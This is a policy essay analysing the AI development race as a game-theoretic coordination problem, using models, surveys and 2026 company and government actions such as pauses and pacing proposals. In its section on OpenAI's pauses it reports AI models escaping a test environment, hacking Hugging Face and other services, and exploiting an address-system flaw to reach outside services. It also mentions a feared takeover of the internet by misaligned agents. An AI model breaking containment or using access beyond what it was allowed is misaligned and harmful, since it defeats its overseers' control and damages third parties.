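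The case for restraint therefore doesn't depend entirely on whether the advantage would be decisive. A decisive advantage is worth more to the winner, but it gives rivals more reason to attack, and the system is probably harder to control. When the advantage is smaller, states have less to gain from winning and less to fear from losing, because a laggard could catch up. Racing looks best to a state that expects a decisive advantage, a passive rival and a controllable system all at once. False beliefs can still do harm. Rendall and colleagues point out that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis even if their deterrents were safe.

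Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues for a prisoner's dilemma among companies as well as states. A developer that races may capture the whole market if the others hold back, and avoids becoming obsolete if they race. Racing is then better either way, which Dasdan considers plausible but not proven.

This argument conflicts with another part of the paper. Dasdan argues that everyone would be better off with restraint because a catastrophe would hit the winner too and a lead may not last. Both points also reduce the gain from racing alone. Dasdan even suggests that hasty deployment could give the winner a negative expected payoff. If that were true when rivals held back, racing alone would be worse than mutual restraint, and the game would not be a prisoner's dilemma.

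In *Who's Driving?*, Robin Young (2025) warns that AGI development may become a prisoner's dilemma unless someone intervenes. In Young's model, developers gain from their own capabilities and from shared knowledge, and lose when rivals advance. The payoffs don't include a catastrophe that would harm everyone, so greater shared danger can't change the game. Cooperation has to come from repeated play, and Young argues that it can last if shared research is valuable enough, verification is cheap enough and punishment is severe enough.

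Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a one-shot dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Powerful new weapons, preemptive strikes and even repeated play make the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds the growing risk of misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

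| Source | Players | What determines the payoff from racing alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | States | War, loss of control and concentrated power outweigh victory | Stag hunt |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Mainly states | Racing is dangerous, and the winner may not dominate | On the border |
| Abraham and colleagues | States | The advantage of being first, minus a shared cost | Dilemma or stag hunt |
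| Root | States | Growth and weapons, then also shared catastrophe | Dilemma, with cooperation possible once catastrophe counts |
| Dasdan | Companies and states | The first mover may take the whole market | Plausibly a dilemma |
| Young | Companies and states | The developer's own capabilities, with no shared catastrophe | May become a dilemma |

These researchers also disagree about what happens if both sides hold back. In Katzke and Futerman's account, neither state builds superintelligence, so neither can lose the race. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, one country still develops AGI, and each has a 50% chance of coming second. A country can therefore improve its odds by accelerating, even if its rival keeps to the slower pace.

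A developer that fears a rival's victory always has a reason to race if the rival is racing, but if the rival is holding back, that fear is a reason to race only if the rival could still win. An agreement to stop short of superintelligence could therefore be more stable than an agreement to build it slowly, provided each side can verify that the other has stopped.

### What surveys can and can't settle

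A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues produced a widely cited estimate of the danger. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) reports that the median respondent saw at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. AI has advanced a great deal since the survey, so the same researchers might answer differently today.

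Aarne and Petrie raised the figure to 10 percent for their own calculation. The researchers' answers allow for the possibility that countries will cooperate, and the danger without cooperation should be higher. The answers probably also left out lesser catastrophes, such as a war between great powers over AI. These are sensible reasons to raise the figure, but they don't determine by how much. Roussel and colleagues chose 15 percent on similar evidence.

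Many Americans are worried too. In a Pew Research Center poll in February 2026, 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 percent said too slowly. In a Yahoo News/YouGov poll in October 2025, 53 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday destroy humanity. If voters punish leaders for racing, such opinions lower T for an American government. These polls are not evidence of how leaders in Beijing see the danger.

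A developer can't compare the payoffs R and T from these figures alone. It also needs to know how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the prize. Suppose a developer that races alone is sure to win, and nothing changes if neither side builds. With a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, racing alone is worse than mutual restraint only if a catastrophe is more than 19 times as bad as winning is good. At 10 percent, the threshold falls to 9 times.

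The relevant probability is also the chance of catastrophe that racing adds, rather than the total chance. In the example from Abraham and colleagues' model, racing while the other country holds back raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 80 percent. If racing adds 5 percentage points to the danger, the dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the loss from a catastrophe is 6 times the advantage of being first. If it adds only 1 point, because most of the danger would exist anyway, the loss has to be 30 times the advantage. Two leaders who both accept the researchers' 5 percent could therefore disagree about whether they are in a stag hunt, because they disagree about how much of that risk comes from racing.

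Returns that countries earn before AGI arrives also make restraint harder to sustain. Suppose, in a repeated version of the same model, that each country sticks to one pace, AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and a country that accelerates alone earns 0.1 more per round until then. With the earlier numbers (A = 10 and B = 2), the shared cost at which restraint becomes an equilibrium rises from 2.4 to 3.3. The model is about countries, but the effect could be strong for companies, which earn money from each new AI model they release.

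### How much winning is worth

Aarne and Petrie's calculation shows how strongly the result depends on the value of winning. They studied an agreement between two powers whose AI chips contain a tamper-resistant processor that could prove to the other side how the chips had been used, or block forbidden uses. If one power secretly breaks the agreement and the other finds out, both race.

Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each power. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. The agreement is stable if

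(value of winning) × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (defector's chance of winning) < 1

If the value of winning is 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, a power gains by defecting only when its chance of winning is above 74 percent, or odds of about 3 to 1. Aarne and Petrie thought that chips of this kind could expose a violation quickly enough to make such good odds very unlikely. The next table applies their formula to other values and shows the chance of winning above which a power gains by defecting.

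| Value of winning | 5% chance of catastrophe | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 84% | 89% | Never pays | Never pays |
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% | Never pays |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% | Never pays |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 48% | 67% |

If the powers are equal, the first to defect should have at least an even chance of winning, so an entry below 50 percent means even instant detection wouldn't prevent defection. At a value of 2 and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, a fairly small head start makes defection the better choice. At a value of 3, an open race with even odds is worth 1.35 to each side, more than the agreement. The game is then a deadlock, in which neither side wants an agreement.

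A higher chance of catastrophe can offset a higher value of winning. When the value of winning is 2, raising the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 33 percent brings the limit back to about 75 percent. Above a certain chance of catastrophe, defection is never the better choice. Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1 divided by the value of winning, but their formula implies 1 minus that fraction, which is one third at a value of 1.5 and one half at a value of 2.

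Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 by judgment, as a figure between two cases. They reasoned that a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount would value winning at somewhere between 2 and 10, while one content with its current position would value it at about 1. A government that mainly fears domination is probably near the lower end, and one that wants to reshape the world near the upper end. The survey of researchers doesn't help choose the figure, because it measures the danger, not states' ambitions.

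Treating defeat as equal to catastrophe also understates the temptation to defect. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If a safe defeat were worth 0.3, the 74 percent limit would fall to 68 percent.

A stable agreement may still require a lot of trust. If a defector's chance of winning is 70 percent, the agreement in the main example is stable, but each side needs to be 83 percent confident that the other will comply. The required confidence falls below 50 percent, making restraint the safer choice, only if the defector's chance of winning is under about 62 percent.

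The kind of verification affects these odds. If the chips only report violations, the other side can respond quickly and the defector's chance stays near 50 percent. But both sides then own many unrestricted chips, and the race after a breach could be sudden and dangerous. Chips that block violations prevent this as long as they work. If one side gets around the block, its lead could be much larger, because the other side's chips would still be restricted.

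A country that is already ahead may refuse to join an agreement. In the main example, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning values racing at 1.08 and the agreement at 1. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could offer concessions, which in this case would have to raise the agreement's value to the leader by at least 8 percent.

### Whose losses count

The models treat a state or company as a single player that bears its share of any disaster, but the people who make the decisions may have different payoffs. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so a catastrophe is financially no worse for them than bankruptcy. If falling behind would also bankrupt the company, they have little financial reason to prefer restraint. Executives and politicians would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else, but they might gain wealth, power or fame from winning the race, even if the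 public benefited much less.

This can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two equal states are in a stag hunt at C = 4. If each state's leader values victory four times as much as the country does but fears a catastrophe no more than the country does, C is only 1 for the leaders, and they face a prisoner's dilemma. Liability and public opinion matter partly because they can bring a leader's payoffs closer to everyone else's.

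Dasdan's argument that everyone would be better off with restraint also assumes that developers consider catastrophic risks when they decide. Dasdan regards this assumption as less secure than the claim that the danger exists, since developers may believe they can control advanced AI despite expert warnings. In that case, the race could still waste money on duplicated research and bidding wars for staff, but the shared danger would no longer give developers a reason to stop.

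### Two players in different games

Disagreement about the danger can put two developers in different games, even if both describe their situation as "the AI race." Dasdan gives an example with these payoffs, listing the first player's payoff and then the second's:

| First player | Second player holds back | Second player races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

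The first player has stag hunt payoffs, but the second has prisoner's dilemma payoffs and always races, so the first races too. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual restraint, which gives each of them 3 instead of 1. The first player can't solve this by proving its good intentions, because the second isn't racing out of fear. It needs to persuade the second player that racing is more dangerous than that player thinks, or change the second player's payoffs in some other way.

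Convincing only one side of the danger may do little to reduce it. Suppose one of two equal states in Roussel and colleagues' model believes C is 10 and the other believes it is 1. The worried state holds back regardless of what its rival does, and the unworried one races alone, which is the outcome it most prefers. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 15 to 12.3 percent.

Overconfidence has a similar effect to ignoring the danger. In Aarne and Petrie's main example, a power with a 72 percent chance of winning would keep the agreement if it put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, because racing would be worth 0.97. If it thought its own engineers were careful enough to halve that risk, racing would be worth 1.03 and it would defect. Rivals can also be too confident of victory. If each power thinks it has a 75 percent chance of winning an open race, at least one must be wrong, but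 each values the race at 1.01, slightly more than the agreement.

Such mistakes seem likely with AI. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so rivals will tend to disagree about who is ahead. A secret cyberattack might also have weakened one side without that side knowing.

Countries may be wrong about whether they are in a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified if a rival is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still thought China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American race would rest partly on the false belief that China is racing, and it could lead China to race. Tan, by contrast, takes the rival's acceleration as given.

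### The costs of slowing down

Restraint would be less attractive if slowing down had large costs of its own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out three arguments for speed:

- Safe AGI could cure diseases, slow aging and make people much richer, so every year of delay has a cost.
- Safety research may depend on progress in AI. Findings about weak systems may not apply to stronger ones, and stronger systems could do some of the safety research themselves.
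- If AI begins to speed up AI research, a small lead could quickly become decisive.

If the first argument is right, delay lowers R. At C = 4 in Roussel and colleagues' model, R is 0.50 and T is 0.20, so the game remains a stag hunt as long as delay reduces each state's payoff by less than 0.30, or 30 percent of the value of a safe win. At C = 2, near the lower threshold, a reduction of 0.05 is enough to turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice.

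The argument for racing is strongest for people who might not live to see the benefits. Suppose racing has an 85 percent chance of leading to safe superintelligence, and a ten-year pause raises this to 95 percent. An older leader with a 70 percent chance of surviving the pause has a 67 percent chance of benefiting if they wait, so they do better by racing. A younger person with a 98 percent chance of surviving it has a 93 percent chance of benefiting if they wait, so they do better by waiting. Two leaders who agree on all the facts can therefore still disagree about whether to pause.

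But a catastrophe could permanently destroy the benefits that a delay would only postpone. For a society that cares about its children and grandchildren, cutting the danger by 10 percentage points justifies a delay that reduces the future's value by less than about a tenth. The argument for speed is persuasive mainly if the danger is small, if waiting wouldn't reduce it much, or if people alive today count for far more than later generations.

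The third argument also gives some support to the other side. As Katzke and Futerman argue, the faster a lead can become decisive, the less time the leader has to make its system safe and the more reason its rivals have to attack. Faster progress thus raises both the prize and the danger, and it isn't obvious which rises more.

The second argument is harder to answer. If safety researchers could learn nothing more without stronger systems, a pause would only postpone the danger. But they can keep studying existing systems, and a race leaves them little time with each one before the next arrives. The argument therefore supports racing less than it supports pacing, in which capabilities grow no faster than safety work.

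Under pacing, however, both sides keep moving toward superintelligence, so each can still lose to the other and has something to gain from moving slightly faster than it promised. A full stop removes that temptation but also delays any safety research that needs stronger systems. The choice between pacing and a full stop depends partly on how much safety research gains from each step in capability, which the surveys of researchers don't measure.

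## What AI companies and governments have said and done

In 2026, the heads of four leading AI companies said AI development should slow down, and two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, paused or delayed some of their training. One explanation is that the companies are in a stag hunt and would hold back if they could count on each other. Another is that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each wants the others to slow down but would keep racing itself if they did. A third is that the statements are publicity, which helps attract staff and investors or influence new laws.

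The best evidence of whether a company is in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma would be what it does after its rivals have visibly stopped, because only a company in a stag hunt would then hold back by choice. The next best evidence is what a company gives up for the sake of restraint. Statements alone can't distinguish the two games, because even a company that plans to race gains if its rivals hold back. Support for an enforced agreement can't either, because companies in both games do better under mutual restraint than under mutual racing.

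### Restraint on condition

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, both indicated they would prefer a pause or a slower pace if their rivals did the same. A developer in a stag hunt would say this, because mutual restraint is its best outcome. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma could honestly say it too, if it meant a pause that bound everyone. To tell the two apart, an interviewer would have to ask whether the company would still hold back if its rivals had already stopped and it was free to continue.

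The following week, Amodei published a 20,000-word essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). He wrote that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. If companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them otherwise. Together with his Davos remarks, this suggests that the obstacle was his beliefs about rivals rather than his preferences. He would rather everyone slowed down, but he had almost no confidence that China would.

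In February, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. OpenAI's safety framework similarly allows "conditional adjustments" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to The Rundown AI. Both policies make sense for a company that would do worse by holding back alone than by racing alongside its rivals (P > S). That is true in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, so the policies don't show what either company would do if its rivals held back. Anthropic's decision is weak evidence against the publicity explanation, since dropping a well-known safety pledge was bound to bring criticism.

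In July, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that now has 1,386 signatures. The signers warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

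Some of the signers described a coordination problem in terms close to those of game theory. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. With the names of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI on one public list, each company could see that senior people at the others took the danger seriously. A move to restraint requires that belief, but it also requires each company to expect its rivals to hold back, and the list gave them little reason to expect that.

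An employee's signature also doesn't commit the employer. Meta AI's chief scientist signed, but in September Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown.

### OpenAI's pauses

The first interruptions to training came after accidents. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. For two weeks, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. In August, it had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described a temporary slowing of "the pace of scaling." Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs stayed on hold while smaller ones continued.

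How much this slowed OpenAI is unclear. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* found that the company's computing power "moved rather than stopped" during the restrictions. By September 11, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that the model was so popular that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to save computing capacity. Around the same time, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. A company short of computing power would give up less than usual by pausing.

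Later that month, experimental models exploited a flaw in the internet's address system to reach outside services, and OpenAI suspended training of its most advanced models. The company resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). It announced the resumption on October 23, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that relied on public announcements could have believed for three weeks that training was still suspended.

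OpenAI later said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost." But a company has its own reasons to stop when its models are attacking its computers and other people's. Semafor interpreted the pauses commercially, writing that "safety is the product" and that OpenAI won't last long if its products are unreliable. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would make the same repairs and then return to racing, so the pauses are weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a rival's restraint. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, told Axios (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026) that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause."

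### September 12

Amodei called for a slowdown eight months after calling one untenable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

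He also thought extra time had become more useful. When others proposed a pause in 2023, models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later systems. Now, he argued, even a year or two more for safety work could greatly reduce the risk. In the game's terms, the first two reasons raise the shared danger and the third raises R, but he didn't claim to trust his rivals more than before.

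The plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress, with help from governments.
3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

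The one unconditional step would make a slowdown easier to check, but it was not itself a slowdown. Checking matters because hidden progress undermines any agreement. A company that plans to cheat has reason to keep observers out, so this commitment is better evidence of good faith than the rest of the essay. The commitment's value depends on what the evaluators can tell others. When the research group METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Rivals would therefore have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

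Three other leaders endorsed the essay within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recounted.

| Leader | Response on September 12 | Specific step in the response |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | None |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | None, but OpenAI soon promised to accept embedded evaluators |
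| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The essay "points towards the right path forward," but the details need work | None |

Musk and Hassabis agreed with slowing down, but neither said how much slower his company would go or when. Altman went further in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), calling embedded evaluators a "great idea" and saying that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law before acting on safety. He also said that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quoted him as saying that progress would remain rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be." Rivals couldn't check whether OpenAI had slowed down in this sense, because nobody can observe how fast it would otherwise have gone.

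A stag hunt can produce this kind of cascade, since one public statement gives each company a reason to expect restraint from the others, but so can the desire for good publicity. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity, midterm elections were 51 days away, and members of Congress wanted to act. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Companies had little to lose by agreeing, so even one in a prisoner's dilemma would have had no reason to stay silent.

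OpenAI's promise to use outside evaluators too is somewhat more informative, because it matched a rival's concrete step, as we would expect in a stag hunt. Still, accepting outside evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, and refusing would have made OpenAI look worse than its main competitor.

#### How much slowing the lead allows

Amodei's plan treats American companies and Chinese developers differently. He argued that companies in democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because if they slowed by more, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

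The American lead over China may be too short to provide the extra year or two Amodei hoped for. In November he put it at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Suppose Chinese developers keep up the pace that American companies would have set without an agreement. If the Americans slow to three quarters of that pace, they lose one week of lead in every four, so a six-month lead is gone after two years, and they have gained six months of extra time. However gradually they slow down, they can't gain more time than the lead they started with unless they fall behind.

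Amodei therefore also favored export controls, which could lengthen the American lead by denying China advanced chips. A longer lead would give American companies more room to hold back, but in Roussel and colleagues' model it also gives the laggard a stronger reason to race. The controls could make the second step of his plan easier and the third harder.

### Can rivals agree to slow down legally?

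On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claim that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI. The claim assumes that such statements can change what rivals do. Farrell and Rabin thought the same about talk between firms that want to cut output. A joint slowdown can look much like a cartel to customers, since both bring fewer new products.

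Companies that slow down together might have to pay damages, while companies that race would not, so the threat of liability lowers the payoff for mutual restraint (R) but not the payoff for racing while others hold back (T). If the danger is only just high enough to make the game a stag hunt, a large enough expected penalty would turn it back into a prisoner's dilemma. The threat also discourages companies from meeting privately to work out details, which leaves them to communicate through essays and social media.

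Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman saw no need to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' answers on the question in *AI & Antitrust*, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. One reason for caution is that companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop AI might also find it easier to discuss prices. A law that set the same limits for every company would avoid this problem, since no company would need its competitors' agreement.

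### Washington, Beijing and London

Such a law seemed unlikely under President Donald Trump, whose position shifted several times. On September 14, the Associated Press reported that Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax." In early October, he announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The White House also issued an Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry. In early November, Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails," provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed to be managed carefully, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation."

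If Trump really thought the danger was a hoax, the United States would be in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock, and only a change of mind about the danger could make restraint attractive. The November condition about China, by contrast, shows that he didn't want to hold back alone, which is true of players in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. He doesn't seem to have said what the United States would do if China held back too. The remarks came before and after an election in which AI was an issue, so a foreign government would have trouble telling policy from campaigning.

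The clearest contact between the US and China came in September, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit and the White House took steps to establish a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could prevent some false alarms, but it doesn't limit either country's progress on AI.

Amodei ranked the larger agreements by difficulty. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared a speed limit to Cold War caps on missiles, which reduced the possible destruction but left each side its deterrent. Slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast," he argued, would lose each side little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. If he is right, both countries do much better under mutual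 restraint (R) than by racing while the other holds back (T). But the missile comparison understates the difficulty, because inspectors can count missiles and an extra missile doesn't help to design the next one.

Chinese developers made no comparable call to slow down, and Berkowitz wrote that nobody in China was having "the same kind of we'd-better-stop moment." American opponents of a slowdown took the absence of such a call as evidence that China would race ahead. It fits equally well with the view of Rendall and colleagues that China doesn't appear determined to race to superintelligence. A country that isn't racing has no reason to announce a slowdown.

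On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The proposal doesn't include a limit on the pace of development. It may help coordination mainly because the United States and China both belong to the G20, so each would see the other hear the same evidence.

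### Anthropic's six-week delay

Also on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. He said no incident had prompted the decision, which sets it apart from OpenAI's pauses. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain a trained model. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

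Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, listed the other measures:

- Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on capabilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in earlier months.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.
- It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei recommends that a law require at least 60.

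Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time, but far from all of it.

He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities worldwide by a median of 2 to 3 days.

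Both could be right, and the difference between them makes this a coordination problem. A company that waits 42 days while its rivals carry on bears the full competitive disadvantage, but the forecasters estimate that it postpones the danger by only 5 to 7 percent of that time. If every leading developer waited 42 days, the postponement could be many times longer, and no company would fall behind the others. Restraint is then worth much more to each company when the rest join in, as it is in a stag hunt. It doesn't follow that R exceeds T, because a company might still gain by continuing while the rest wait.

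The delay was also small compared with how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Even if the company made no progress for six weeks, which would make it slower than it could have been, as Altman had put it, the other 46 weeks of the year at double speed would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed.

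#### Was it a costly signal?

A delay is a convincing signal only if a company that meant to race would have found it too expensive. Some of the evidence suggests that this delay cost Anthropic little. The company announced it 11 days after selling $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, too late to affect the offering price. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Shares move for many reasons, but investors didn't treat the delay as a serious loss.

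Commenters on the forum LessWrong raised other doubts in response to StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining a set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another noted that the delay would end around when the new Congress took office. Better security for model weights would also help Anthropic in an all-out race, because a rival that steals the weights also gains the lead they provide.

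Other commenters found the announcement more credible. Roger Dearnaley pointed out that moving so many researchers away from capabilities is a sacrifice in itself, and Jacob Young expected that an employee would expose the company if the delay were a cover for racing. The reassignment seems to be the strongest evidence of restraint, since those researchers would otherwise be making the next model more capable. But a third commenter thought Amodei wouldn't cheat on safety until perhaps the last few months before superintelligence, because doing so earlier would waste trust for a minor gain. If so, good behavior now is weak evidence of how the company would behave near the end of the race.

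Dearnaley also suggested that the payoffs had changed. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had made it harder for Chinese companies to train models on the output of American ones, and that the American companies were less worried about Chinese developers catching up. If so, they had less to lose by slowing down, and the delay wouldn't show much about trust. The Soviet troop cuts are hard to interpret for the same reason.

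### Did anyone match it?

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and that a company have to prove that its safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. OpenAI favored measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

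Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that OpenAI didn't say in its post where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In October, OpenAI had promised in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that concrete proposals for pacing would follow soon. A shared measure is a useful start, since companies can't keep an agreement they interpret differently. But the post commits OpenAI to nothing until others agree, so a developer in any of the games could have written it.

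OpenAI didn't announce a matching delay. It could argue that it had already slowed down by a similar amount in the summer and autumn, although it did so after its own models had escaped control. None of Google, SpaceXAI or the Chinese developers appears to have announced a comparable delay by December 5. Rojas observed that OpenAI and Google had kept updating their models frequently. That is weak evidence of racing, because companies can release new products from models they trained months ago.

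Five days is also very little time for a rival to decide on a response, let alone carry it out. If no rival ever responds, a company would be expected to resume in January in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

### The case against the companies

David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, suspected that the calls for pacing were a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Large companies can afford auditors, evaluators and legal staff more easily than small ones, and a limit on the pace of progress could keep the current leaders ahead. Expensive requirements for every company would protect the leaders, but a limit that applied only to the most capable models would restrain them and let smaller companies catch up.

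Self-interest doesn't rule out a stag hunt, however. Payoffs include profits, so a company that expects to do well under mutual restraint has another reason to prefer it, which makes its promise to hold back more believable. The objection is about the public, which could be worse off under an arrangement that suits the companies.

Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that failure to do so would prove his point. Anthropic's delay partly meets that challenge. Other critics doubt that a company should set its own pace at all. Anthropic chooses the standard its next model must meet, judges whether the model meets it, and decides when to end the delay, while its competitors and shareholders wait. Embedded evaluators could report a bad decision but not overrule it. Amodei accepts much of this criticism, since he wants a law that would block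 companies from training or deploying models past certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety.

A more basic charge is that Anthropic helps cause the race it warns about. On November 18, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The signers, who included safety researchers and people who want faster progress, objected that the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the pledges Anthropic had dropped in February.

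Amodei's defense is a "race to the top", in which a successful company makes good safety practices attractive to its rivals. He concedes that a company at the front influences its rivals' practices more strongly but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races this way, one toward superintelligence and one toward a safety standard he considers woefully inadequate. He added that, as Amodei admits, a company can set an example from second place.

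Dearnaley offered a different defense. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is about an 80 percent chance that things would go well if it moved quickly, but only a 60 percent chance if someone else did. Stopping alone would then seem to make a good outcome less likely. Tan called this motive the saviour premium. It justifies refusing to stop alone, but not refusing to stop together with others.

### What so short a record can't reveal

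Nobody has yet seen how a leading AI company behaves when it knows its rivals have stopped, and that would be the best test of which game it is in. The companies also reacted to the same events at about the same time. The Hugging Face attack made AI look more dangerous and alarmed voters and Congress, so the September statements could reflect fear of a catastrophe, fear of regulation or both.

The companies may not all face the same payoffs. Anthropic's delay is not evidence of Musk's preferences, and one holdout such as Meta could change what the others are willing to do. Executives' statements are also poor evidence of what the American and Chinese governments want, although the last step of Amodei's plan depends on those governments.

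Even Anthropic's restraint is hard to judge so far. The delay has lasted a few weeks, outsiders can't see how much training the company is doing in the meantime, and the decision on whether to extend it is due in January.
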